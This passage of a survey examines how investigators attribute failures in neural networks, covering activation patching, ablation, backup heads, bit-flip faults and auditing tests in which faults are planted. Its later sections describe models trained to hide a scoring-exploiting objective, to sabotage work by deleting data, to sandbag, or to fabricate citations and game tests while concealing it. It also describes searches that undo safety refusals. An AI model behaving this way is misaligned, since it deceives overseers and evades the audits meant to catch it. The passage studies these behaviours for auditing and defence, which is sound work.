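Suppose the car that drove on towards a pedestrian had a perfect monitor, which sounded an alarm a second before every failure and at no other time. The investigator would know which second of the recording to examine. But the alarm would have sounded whether the training data contained too few people like this one, quantisation had blurred the pedestrian out of the representation, or the serving software had delivered a frame late. Predicting the type of failure would not help much either, because "does not brake" describes the failure without identifying the fault that caused it.

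A probe learns whatever separates failed runs from successful ones, which may have little to do with the fault. A fast car can stray further from a human driver's path in three seconds than a slow one can, which is presumably part of why the car's state predicts VAD's failures so well. That doesn't mean the speedometer is broken. Likewise, a direction in activation space that predicts failure could be a sign of a difficult scene or a consequence of an error several layers earlier.

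## Changing internal activations to locate a failure

To separate causes from symptoms, researchers change an activation and run the model again. For example, if a car that failed to brake for a pedestrian now brakes, the activation affected the outcome. If the car still doesn't brake, either the activation had nothing to do with the failure or another part of the network compensated for the change.

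### Ablation, knockout and patching

Ablation replaces an activation with a neutral value, such as zero or an average. Researchers then measure how much less probable the correct answer becomes. For a question q about an image I with the correct answer a, the drop in log-probability is

Δ = log p(a | I, q) − log p(a | I, q, with the ablation).

Suppose a VLM has to say whether a pedestrian is ahead, and assigns a probability of 0.80 to the correct answer, "yes". After researchers ablate the tokens that cover the pedestrian, the probability falls to 0.20. The drop in log probability is ln(0.80 ÷ 0.20) = 1.39. A fall from 0.08 to 0.02 gives the same result, because the formula depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. A negative value means the ablation made the correct answer more likely.

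Attention knockout leaves the activation in place but stops one position from attending to another. Suppose the position that produces the answer puts a weight of 0.5 on the pedestrian's tokens, 0.3 on the road and 0.2 on the sky. Researchers set the pedestrian weight to zero and scale the others up to 0.6 and 0.4 so that the weights still sum to 1. Information about the pedestrian can still reach the answer through other positions or at other layers. An MLP knockout sets the output of a feedforward block to zero at chosen positions.

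Activation patching needs two runs, for example one in which the car failed to brake and a nearly identical one in which it braked. Researchers copy one activation from the successful run (the source) into the failed run (the destination). If m is the lead of "brake" over "drive on" in the model's scores, the usual measure of success is

recovery = (m_patched − m_destination) ÷ (m_source − m_destination).

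With a lead of −2 in the failed run, +3 in the successful run and +2 after patching, patching restores 4 of the 5 points separating the two runs, a recovery of 0.8.

In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) patched activations in four language models processing short Python programs. In some programs, a comment or name contradicted the code, such as the word "odd" above code that tests for even numbers. These contradictions lowered the models' accuracy at predicting program output by about 40 percentage points on average. Recovery from patching peaked around layer 2 at the changed word, around layers 10 and 11 at a few later tokens, and from about layer 23 at the last position.

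Two of those peaks are nearly inevitable, because swapping the changed word's vector in an early layer is almost the same as changing the word, and swapping the last position's vector in a late layer is almost the same as swapping the answer. The tokens in between are more informative because the procedure doesn't guarantee that they matter. Their median recovery was 0.52, although Abdelsalam and colleagues counted only tokens that reached 0.3.

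### Seven operations and four failure modes

Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Fail?*, used ablation and both kinds of knockout to study wrong answers about pictures. (This is not the Gupta team that sorted crash videos.) They tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, whose language model has 36 layers. The questions came from GQA, a dataset that breaks each question into steps and marks the relevant objects in the picture. For example, to answer "What is the piece of furniture to the right of the white refrigerator?", the model must find the refrigerator, check its colour, work out what is to its right and name that object.

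The researchers used 3,500 questions, 500 for each of seven operations. They applied each intervention to one layer at a time and recorded the largest drop in the correct answer's log-probability. For the ablation, they replaced the object's tokens with the average of all the image's tokens at that layer.

They then compared the questions the model got right with those it got wrong using Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two average drops divided by their typical spread. A positive d means the intervention caused a larger average drop on questions the model had answered correctly. In the table, a dash marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

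| Operation | Accuracy | Object ablated | Attention from answer to object blocked | MLP knocked out at the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select (find an object) | 60.4% | +0.75 | – | −0.80 |
| Relate (work out a spatial relation) | 44.8% | −0.17 | −0.32 | −0.17 |
| Verify (check a property or relation) | 86.4% | – | – | −0.71 |
| Query (name an attribute) | 67.4% | – | – | +0.33 |
| Exist (check that something is there) | 82.5% | – | −0.15 | −0.27 |
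| Choose (pick between alternatives) | 89.4% | – | – | – |
| Filter (narrow down by an attribute) | 90.0% | – | – | – |

Gupta, Xu and colleagues sort these patterns into four failure modes. The clearest is grounding failure, which appears in the select questions. Ablating the object lowered the log-probability by 0.98 on average when the model was right, but by only 0.49 when it was wrong. They conclude that on the questions it got wrong, the model never came to depend on the object it was supposed to find.

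The relate questions show the reverse pattern, which the paper calls reasoning failure. Blocking attention to the object did more damage on questions the model got wrong, mainly in layers 28 to 35. The paper infers that access to the correct visual information "actively harms" performance, but the numbers don't support this. Blocking lowered the probability of the *correct* answer, and at its peak the drop averaged 0.298 on the failed questions and 0.164 on the others. Attention to the object was evidently making the correct answer more likely, so the model failed these questions for some other reason.

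In attribute extraction failure, which covers verify, query and exist questions, the model depends on the object about as much when it answers incorrectly as when it answers correctly. It seems to find the object but fail to use it to produce the right answer. The feedforward blocks at the answer position distinguish correct from incorrect answers, but in opposite directions for verify and query, so the category may include more than one problem.

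The fourth mode is language-prior dominance, where the model relies more on the wording of the question than on the picture. For choose and filter, ablating the object had little effect, and no intervention separated right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers replaced the pictures with plain grey or random noise, the model kept 66% of its accuracy on filter and 51% on choose, compared with 43% on verify and 32% on relate. For choose, that amounts to about 46% correct, which is no better than guessing between the two possible answers to a question such as "Is the chain black or yellow?"

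Only some of these results carried over to a second model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. The effects at the answer position were again significant for query (+0.48) and exist (−0.60). Select and relate showed no significant effects at all, while choose and filter, which had shown none in Qwen, showed some. Gupta, Xu and colleagues suggest that LLaVA's image tokens carry less information specific to each object, so ablating an object's tokens removes less information. Even within Qwen, the location of spatial mistakes varied between datasets. On another dataset, where each question asks for one spatial judgement, the differences were mostly in the feedforward blocks at the object's own position.

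The four modes describe averages over hundreds of questions, so they can't show what went wrong in any one question. If the drops follow bell curves, a d of 0.32 means that a randomly chosen wrong answer shows a larger drop than a randomly chosen right one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even for select, with a d of 0.75, the figure is only about 70%. The classification also depends only on the operation, so every failed select question counts as a grounding failure, even if the model found the object and made a mistake later.

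### Invented answers in language models

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) came closer to explaining individual failures. The researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's feedforward blocks with a substitute built from learned features, somewhat like those of an SAE. For a given prompt, they graphed how the features affected one another. They then strengthened or suppressed the important features in the original model to see whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

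The researchers used one graph to explain why the model declines to answer some questions and invents answers to others. Features for "can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up name. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, the model claimed that Batkin plays chess.

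The same mechanism can fail even when no one changes the activations. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named one he did not write. His name was presumably familiar enough to switch off the refusal, even though the model could not recall his papers. An engineer could record in an FMEA that the refusal is a safeguard and that familiarity is a poor signal for disabling it. However, the method is far from routine, as the researchers reported useful insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

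In *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail*, Ding, Fan and colleagues (2026) looked for a description that would fit many kinds of failure. They trained probes for seven activities, including recalling facts, committing to an answer and checking it, and tracked the probes' scores through each response. In Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, the ratio of checking to commitment averaged 4.2 in correct responses and 1.1 in completely wrong ones.

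The probes' training labels came from rules that used the type of task, the position in the text and the label given to the output, rather than from annotations of where in a response the model was checking anything. If those rules assign less checking to wrong answers, the probes will find less checking in them.

A better test was whether the probes could identify a known disturbance. Ding and colleagues wrote adversarial prompts, each meant to disrupt one of the seven activities, for example by planting a false premise or discouraging the model from checking its work. The intended activity showed the largest internal change in only 15% to 17% of cases, compared with 14% expected from guessing. Ding and colleagues accept that their method cannot identify the targeted activity. Successful attacks coincided with broad internal changes, but an investigator needs to know which change came first.

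### Backups and counterweights

Ablating one component of a model may change how the others behave, though people who use the method usually assume it doesn't. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers ablated one attention layer of the language model Chinchilla 7B during factual recall, another attention layer increased its effect to compensate.

In a simple calculation from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), an attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention block, adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word. Removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, so later components must have made up the other 0.3. Judging the head by the drop alone would understate its contribution by more than half.

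Changing a model's internal activations sometimes has almost no effect on its output. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the small language model GPT-2 should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads produce much of that prediction. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes Mary's lead over John by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate.

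To find backups, Gong and colleagues remove the known heads first and then each remaining head in turn. A head scores highly if removing it at this stage does much more damage than removing it from the intact model. This method separated the eight backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. They also prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component until something else fails. An FMEA has much the same limitation because it considers one failure at a time. Their method requires the analyst to know the main components already, but an investigator starting from an unexplained crash does not know them.

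Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that these components are spares at all. They argue that many of them are counterweights, which work against the main component all the time. Instead of deleting the main component's signal, they turned it down gradually and measured what a second component contributed to the correct answer:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the main signal is removed and −1 when it is reversed. A component with own = 1 and γ = −1.5 contributes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 in the normal model, so it slightly opposes the correct answer. With the main signal removed, it contributes +1, so an ordinary ablation would make it look like a backup that had just switched on.

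Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false statements in four language models. Of 81 components, 68 followed such a line reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three settings of λ predicted the values at settings in between with a median error of 9% of each component's range. A dormant spare should stay flat until another component fails and then jump, so these results are fairly good evidence against dormant spares, at least on this task. They also examined GPT-2's heads on the Mary and John sentences, and the seven that followed the law were all counterweights.

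The difference between a backup component and one that works against the correct answer matters for attributing faults. A backup plays no part in a failure that happens while the main component is working. A component that works against the correct answer in ordinary runs could contribute to a failure even when nobody has changed the model's activations.

### States the model would never produce

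An ablated or patched network may also compute something it never would in use. Gupta, Xu and colleagues chose the average of an image's tokens as their neutral value because they regard it as a state the model could have processed, but it may not be. If half the tokens have the activation (2, 0) and the other half (0, 2), the average is (1, 1), which no token has. When they used zeros instead, the effect for "relate" stayed significant, but they also found significant effects for "exist" and "choose", which they had not found with the average.

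Changing internal activations often pushes them outside the model's normal range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examined three popular methods, including SAE reconstruction and patching along an average direction, and all three did this even when the output changed as intended. The choice of replacement values can also determine the conclusion. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), setting neurons to zero and giving them values from other inputs led to opposite conclusions about the same neurons.

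*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a finding by Makelov and colleagues that a patch can produce the expected output by activating a parallel pathway the model does not normally use. Other researchers dispute how often this happens. When it does, the expected output doesn't show that the patched activations caused the failure.

Researchers usually repeat the intervention with a random direction to check whether any change of the same size would have the same effect. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, found a case where this check was too weak. In three models, including a sentence in the prompt in which an expert endorsed a wrong answer raised the rate of that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the models used the sentence again when they later explained their choice.

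In one model, a direction in the activations very accurately encoded which answer the expert had endorsed, and changing it had a clearly larger effect on the explanation than changing a random direction. Eftekharizadeh then fitted another direction in the same way but with scrambled labels, so that it carried no information about the endorsed answer. Changing that direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect came from a general sensitivity to changes in that region of the activations.

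### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Suppose a driving model has two internal signals, A and B. Both switch on whenever a pedestrian is ahead, and either alone is enough to make the car brake. One engineer explains the braking by A and another by B. Both explanations predict the car's behaviour perfectly on every road and are equally simple, so we can't choose between them by accuracy or simplicity.

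*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) analyzes an abstract version of this case and shows that interventions on single components can resolve it. Switching on either A or B alone on an empty road makes the car brake, so only the explanation that includes both remains.

Real networks have many more than two candidates. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) searched small networks exhaustively and found many different circuits, or sets of components, that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. A single circuit's computation could also be interpreted in several ways. These explanations were incompatible, yet all met strict causal criteria.

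Small networks trained on toy tasks might be unusually open to alternative explanations, so *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected neuron groups in ordinary language models. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. This is a problem for investigating failures, because low-confidence answers are presumably more likely to be wrong.

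The analyst's decisions add to the ambiguity. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) argues that evidence about circuits is not robust to reasonable changes in the analysis. It cites a survey by Miller and colleagues, who found that scores for how well a circuit explains a behaviour are highly sensitive to seemingly trivial choices in the ablation. Two competent investigators following accepted practice could therefore attribute the same crash to different components.

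### Where to repair the model

Locating a fault in a neural network doesn't seem to show researchers which part to change to fix it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared where patching located a fact in a language model with how well researchers could change that fact by editing each layer. After accounting for which layer was edited, the patching results explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in editing success.

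Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, found a similar gap when they changed activations instead of weights. They studied mistakes in which a language model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and does the rest of the calculation correctly. In one example, a single wrong sign led Qwen2.5-72B to give the determinant of a matrix as 323 instead of 83.

In five models and two kinds of problem, 70% to 100% of the errors the researchers could locate arose in the last quarter of the layers. They then subtracted the direction for "minus" at those layers to see whether wrongly written minus signs would turn into pluses. On new problems, this changed between 4% and 93% of the wrong minus signs. Phi-4, the model with the most sharply located errors, was also the hardest to change.

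Agarwal and colleagues attribute Phi-4's resistance partly to redundancy, since about 15 layers contribute to the sign. The wrong sign also had a median lead of 17.8 on determinants, or odds of more than 50 million to one. They also suggest that layers that amplify an already chosen sign resist this kind of change. Their results count against this, because Llama-3.3-70B has layers of this type and was among the easiest models to change.

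Changing the sign often did not repair the solution. In Llama, the same subtraction removed minus signs whether they were right or wrong, and it ruined 131 of 138 determinant solutions in which the minus had been correct. Copying in average activations from correct runs repaired almost nothing, apparently because the layers that write the sign do the same thing in correct and incorrect solutions. If so, the error appears in these layers, but its cause lies elsewhere.

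Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, tried both kinds of repair on the same failure. Their language-model agents often asked needless questions. For example, an agent told to ship the draft addressed to Sam would ask which draft the user meant, even though the workspace contained only one such draft. In each of five model families, changing the activation along one direction at one layer turned 72% to 100% of these questions into actions. Changing it along random directions affected at most one case. The 72% to 100% results required pushing the activation beyond its typical value for acting. Moving it only to that value changed 12% to 20% of cases in four of the families.

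In four model families, a probe showed that the activations correctly encoded that the request was clear, although a failure to recognise this had seemed the obvious cause. In the two families where the researchers altered that encoding, the behaviour hardly changed. Improving the model's ability to detect ambiguity would therefore have meant working on something that was not broken.

Zavattari and colleagues then retrained the models on corrected examples, adjusting either the located layers or all of them. Retraining only the located layers was reliably better in one of the five model families, Qwen, where retraining every layer also suppressed questions that the agent should have asked. Retraining every layer worked better in three families, and the result in the fifth varied between runs. The researchers had written a rule to predict which method would work, and later revised it, but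 both versions failed.

An earlier problem in the same project came from the software around the network, not the network itself. The agents kept repeating questions that the user had already answered, and stopped only when the researchers changed the software so that each agent could see its own previous question. Patching would not have found that fault, which is a good reason to check the inputs first.

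Testing a small intervention may be more useful than finding a precise location. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) reports that location added little to predictions of whether an intervention would have the desired effect. The response to a small dose of the intervention predicted the response to larger doses much better, with an AUROC of about 0.8 in three models.

### Correcting a capability instead of an activation

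An investigator can intervene in some systems without access to the network's internals. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that follow instructions such as "walk from the kitchen to the living room" in simulated buildings. The study divided an agent's work into four capabilities: perception, memory, planning and decision. Each capability produces an output that can be compared with a correct version. For instance, an image-labelling model supplies the objects in view, and an expert navigator with a map of the whole building supplies the route.

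When an agent fails, the software looks for every step at which one of the capabilities made an error. It corrects a single error, lets the agent continue from there and checks whether the run now succeeds. If correcting any one of several errors would have made the run succeed, the software attributes the failure to the earliest. Suppose an agent overlooks a green door at step 4 and plans a bad route at step 6. If correcting either error lets the agent reach the bedroom, the software classifies the failure as a perception failure.

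Chen and colleagues tested three agents and then tried to repair the failures by replacing the outputs of the capability at fault. This worked for 81% to 97% of the failures, with the highest rates for decision errors. It is stronger evidence than a probe or an average over many questions can provide, because each repair is tested on a single run and judged by whether the agent completes the task. A developer can also use a finding like "perception failed at step 4" to locate the image involved, whereas "layer 33" would need further research.

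A successful correction can point to the wrong capability. The expert navigator knows the whole building, so a perfect route might rescue an agent whose planning was reasonable given its poor information. The rule about the earliest error prevents this only if the software detects the earlier mistake and correcting it also rescues the run. If two errors would each have been enough to ruin the run, correcting only one doesn't rescue it, so the method identifies no cause.

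The method also depends on a simulator that can replay the run and on capabilities whose outputs are separate. In older self-driving software, an engineer could easily investigate a missed pedestrian by adding the pedestrian to the list of detected objects and rerunning the planner. An end-to-end model has no such list, so the engineer would have to add the pedestrian to the latent representation, and would first need to know how that model encodes pedestrians.

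## Tests on models whose fault is known in advance

The cause of a natural failure is not known in advance, so investigators who disagree about which component was responsible cannot check their explanations, however plausible, against a known answer.

Researchers can test how well people or AI agents find faults in neural networks by planting the faults themselves. One team trains a flaw into a model and gives the model to investigators who don't know what the flaw is. Over enough models, the share of flaws they find gives a success rate. Including some sound models also gives a rate of false accusations.

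### The hidden-objective game

In the best-known test of this kind, a game run at Anthropic in 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had four teams investigate the model that exploits its scoring system and puts chocolate in recipes. The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that they had also trained to keep its objective secret. Three teams found the objective. The fourth could only question the model, while those three also had its weights and training data. More access evidently helped, but the three teams could read activations as well as search the data, so the game doesn't show which of the two mattered.

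A human team can play this auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh each time. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same model to an agent that could chat with it, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to finding the objective. However, the researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, so the rates may overstate its ability.

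The interpretability tools in those attempts depended on the training documents used to plant the objective, which an investigator may not have. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version of the game without the training data. Agents won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. This is good evidence that activations can reveal something that questioning misses, although agents with an NLA still usually failed.

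### Picking out the saboteurs

Everyone in the hidden-objective game knew that the model had a fault, which an inspector usually doesn't know. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two benign ones. An auditing agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

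The auditor classified all five models correctly. The agent's own report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged suspicious conversations with the other two, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid them, partly because the benign models also misbehaved occasionally. A hazard list compiled from average scores could miss rare failures in the same way.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studies models that deliberately underperform on tests. Its game involved ten models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate a detection rate. SAEs and probes looked promising only after the game, when the researchers already knew which models were underperforming. According to the paper, this is not strong evidence that the tools would have worked in a blind test. The same caution applies to many interpretability demonstrations, where the researcher knows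 what to look for before examining the model.

### Fifty-six models and fourteen behaviours

A tool may find a single planted flaw by luck. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) therefore built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, flattering users or writing code that passes its tests without solving the problem. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

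The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for every model and tool.

| Additional tool | Uses activations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
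| Many generated texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Many generated openings, after which the model writes the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Many generated beginnings of the model's own answer | No | 51.6% |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Summaries of standard test conversations | No | 30.9% |
| Pushing activations towards "honesty" | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work from outside the model. A second language model writes many varied inputs, and the agent reads the results. When the agent had to write such inputs itself, it succeeded no more often than with chat alone, partly because it often didn't use the tool.

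The benefit of the internal tools depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. On models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, the agent's success rate averaged 46.9% across five internal tools, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models trained on conversations with the same concealment, it was about 34% with or without the tools. After the stronger concealment training, the internal tools made the agent slightly worse on both kinds of model. The best external tool reached 86.6% on the easiest group, but it works by having the model continue documents, the same kind of text those models were trained on.

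Some low scores may be due more to the investigating agent than to the tool. For the models that faked their way through coding tests, the SAE revealed features for the input format of programming contests, a strong clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. In another case, an SAE helped the agent detect models' bias against AI regulation, but two external tools helped more. The agent detected the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with an SAE, and 15 of 16 with each of the two external tools.

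Most of these results are about finding hazards, not attributing faults. An agent that discovers that a model invents citations, for example, has not identified which training documents or weights are responsible.

These tests can also mislead when a model lacks the fault it was trained to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B. A model passed if it showed its intended behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen did. Only seven passed, so an investigator who finds nothing in one of the other six might be right.

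### When asking is enough

A tool can also seem to work because the answer was easy to get without it. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with 720 small models, each trained to follow a known rule. In one scenario, the model reads ten facts about a car, such as its year and colour, and answers whether to buy it. The rule uses one to four of these facts. Some models learned to explain their rule faithfully, some learned no explanation, and some learned to cite facts the rule doesn't use.

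Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any internal tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I ÷ 2)

Here I is the information, measured in nats, that the tool's output adds about the model's next answer beyond the examples and explanations already available. If a tool adds 0.02 nats, accuracy can rise by at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1, or ten percentage points. A tool that adds no information about the answer can't raise accuracy, even if it reveals other things about the model.

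An agent saw ten of a model's answers, sometimes with one extra source of information, and had to predict its other answers.

| Extra information | No explanation learned | Faithful explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
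| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model to explain its answer works best when the explanation is faithful and does harm when it isn't. Gradients measure how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if the numbers encoding one fact changed slightly, and relevance patching refines this method. Both methods helped slightly, whether or not the explanations were faithful.

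The planted rules let Zhong and colleagues check why. Each method gives every fact an importance score. Whether the fact was in the rule accounted for a further 56% of the variation in scores from relevance patching and 19% in scores from gradients, but at most about 2% in scores from the SAE methods and another tool that reads activations. Scores from the SAE methods and that tool depended far more on which fact was being scored, or on things the researchers did not measure, than on whether the model used the fact. An AI agent then spent a day trying 78 ways to improve the results and gained only another point or two.

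### Flipped bits and lost precision

Reliability engineers plant smaller faults by flipping a single bit in a chip's memory, as radiation or a failing circuit might, and then check the output. If it is wrong and the system reports no error, they call this silent data corruption.

The damage depends heavily on which bit flips. Many models store each weight in a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the scale of the number) and seven for the fraction. Starting from a weight of 0.5, the possible results are:

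| Flipped bit | How many such bits | New value of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1 | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 | 1 |
| Other exponent bits | 6 | 0.125 or less, some almost zero |
| Fraction | 7 | Between 0.504 and 0.75 |

The enormous value will probably overflow within a few steps, and software can easily detect the overflow. The other 15 flips each leave a number between −0.5 and 1, which a check for infinite or invalid values would miss.

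Most of those 15 are probably harmless in a large model. Suppose the weight is one of 4,096 in a sum, each about 0.5 in size and multiplied by an activation of about 1. If the signs are random, the sum is typically around 32. Reversing the sign of one weight changes the sum by about 1, or 3%. So a test has to count the flips that noticeably change the output separately from those that don't.

A fault's effect also depends on its location. A bit flip in an activation affects one computation, while one in a weight persists until the software reloads the model. If the weight belongs to the vector for a rare word, the fault may have no effect until that word appears. In a language model, a wrong token also becomes part of the input for every later token, so a brief error can have a lasting effect.

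*Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) reviews several tools for tests in which the fault is known in advance. PyTorchFI injects faults by flipping bits or altering larger blocks of numbers. It has been used for more than ten million injections, but in convolutional networks, an older design for processing images. FT-Transformer is used to study hardware errors in vision transformers, and ATTNChecker checks attention for infinite or invalid values. Rates of silent corruption measured in convolutional networks may not apply to a model that writes text one token at a time or combines text with camera images.

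Reduced precision changes every weight slightly rather than one weight a lot. It is also unusually convenient to plant as a fault, because engineers can run the full-precision and low-precision versions of a driving model on the same recorded frames. If a phantom pedestrian appears only in the low-precision version, they know that reduced precision caused it. Pitale and colleagues had to estimate the quantisation entries in their FMEA by judgement, and this kind of comparison could replace some of those estimates with counts.

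### Bugs in the code around the weights

Jahan and colleagues describe a real bug in a widely used software library. To save time, one function merges the query, key and value matrices into one but leaves the old ones in memory. If a developer later fine-tunes the model with a common method that attaches small trainable matrices to existing ones, the small matrices are attached to the old ones, which no longer affect the output. Training finishes without an error message and every number looks normal, so the only sign of the bug is that the model behaves exactly as it did before fine-tuning.

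The DEFault++ paper reports that more than a third of faults specific to attention have silent or delayed symptoms, about twice the rate for older neural networks. To study such faults, the researchers planted them in seven transformer models and collected 5,556 labelled training runs. Their tool, DEFault++, measures how each component behaves during training. It first decides whether there is a fault, then assigns it to one of 12 categories and picks one of 45 root causes.

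For the first step, DEFault++ had F1 scores from 0.826 to 0.909, better than four earlier tools. In a study with 21 developers, the share of correct repairs rose from 57.1% without the tool to 83.3% with it. The second result is stronger evidence about attribution, because a developer has to know what is broken to choose the right repair. But DEFault++ needs measurements from the training run. An investigator with only the finished model from a crashed car would have to train it again or get the measurements from the developer, if they were kept.

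A planted bug can have more than one correct diagnosis. In *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) tested tools on neural networks with real and planted mistakes, such as a wrong learning rate or a missing layer. The best tool found an average of 31% of the faults on the original list. They then searched for other changes that repaired the network at least as well and accepted those as answers too, which raised the best result to 61% with the same tools. GPT-4 reached 91%, perhaps because programmers tend to make the same mistakes.

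Two mistakes may do damage only in combination, as with the snowstorm and the gap in the training data, and fixing either is then enough to prevent it. The researcher knows which mistake she introduced, but it may not be the only fault.

### Same refusals, different activations

Some experiments plant a difference that ordinary tests should miss. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, altered three small language models so that they still refused harmful requests but were internally much closer to complying. The altered models refused direct requests at least as often as the originals, and tests with disguised requests showed no consistent difference. A probe trained on the models' activations to separate refusals from compliance worked almost perfectly on both versions, so it did not expose the change either.

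Changing the activations did. Jiang and colleagues' Latent Vulnerability Score compares the harmlessness S of the normal answer y with that of the answer y′ after a small internal change δ:

score = max(0, S(y) − S(y′)) ÷ (ln(1 + ‖δ‖) + 0.0001)

If a change of length 9 lowers harmlessness from 3 to 1.85, the score is 1.15 ÷ 2.30 = 0.5. A high score means that a small change lowers harmlessness a lot. A model that is already harmful scores near zero because its harmlessness can't fall much further, so the measure makes sense only alongside ordinary tests.

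| Model | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.08 | 0.22 |

The difference for Qwen was not statistically clear on this score, though it was on a related test. Random changes of the same size rarely had much effect on any of the models, which suggests the weakness lies in particular directions.

Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DANGERLENS*, varied the models' training history instead of designing a weakness. They gave one copy of a model only safety training, and trained another on harmful examples before giving it the same safety training. Both copies refused almost everything on a standard test. The researchers converted internal states into lists of the 20 words that each state pointed to most strongly. They then had a language model pick out the words that named harmful goals or means, without showing it which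 copy each word came from.

Copies with the harmful history had more such words on average at all three model sizes. The largest average gap was 0.106 words per list, or roughly one extra word in every nine lists. This gap is small, but further training on harmful examples also undid the safety training faster in these copies, at least early on. The words alone would be weaker evidence, since a model has to represent what a request is about to refuse it. Yang and colleagues try to allow for this by counting words for recognising danger separately from words for carrying out harm.

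### A hazard or only a potential one

Thomas's definition of a hazard rests on worst-case conditions, so the same weights can be part of a hazard in one deployment and not in another. If a company runs the model on its own servers and lets users send it only text, nobody outside the company can push its activations in the dangerous direction, and the weakness is closer to a dormant fault. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can change the activations or train the model further, and the worst case includes people who do so deliberately.

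Jiang and colleagues also ran an automated search for harmful text inputs against both the original and altered versions of Llama. The search succeeded on 52% of test requests with the altered version and 16% with the original, so text alone may sometimes reach the weakness. They do not claim that text generally can, and they have not tested whether the weakness survives quantisation.

An internal difference between two models is, by itself, weak grounds for listing a hazard. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that ordinary models with nearly identical benchmark scores often have very different internal profiles, for instance in how many dimensions their activations occupy. The paper treats such differences as possible signs of hidden weaknesses. But if most pairs of models differ internally, an engineer needs an experiment like the one behind the Latent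 Vulnerability Score to learn which differences can lead to harm.

It is also unclear how common such weaknesses are. Jiang and colleagues tested five published models, and none of the four with safety training showed a large effect. One of these four, Qwen2.5-7B, complied with 16 of 60 harmful requests after a targeted change and 8 of 60 after a random one.

### Planted faults and natural ones

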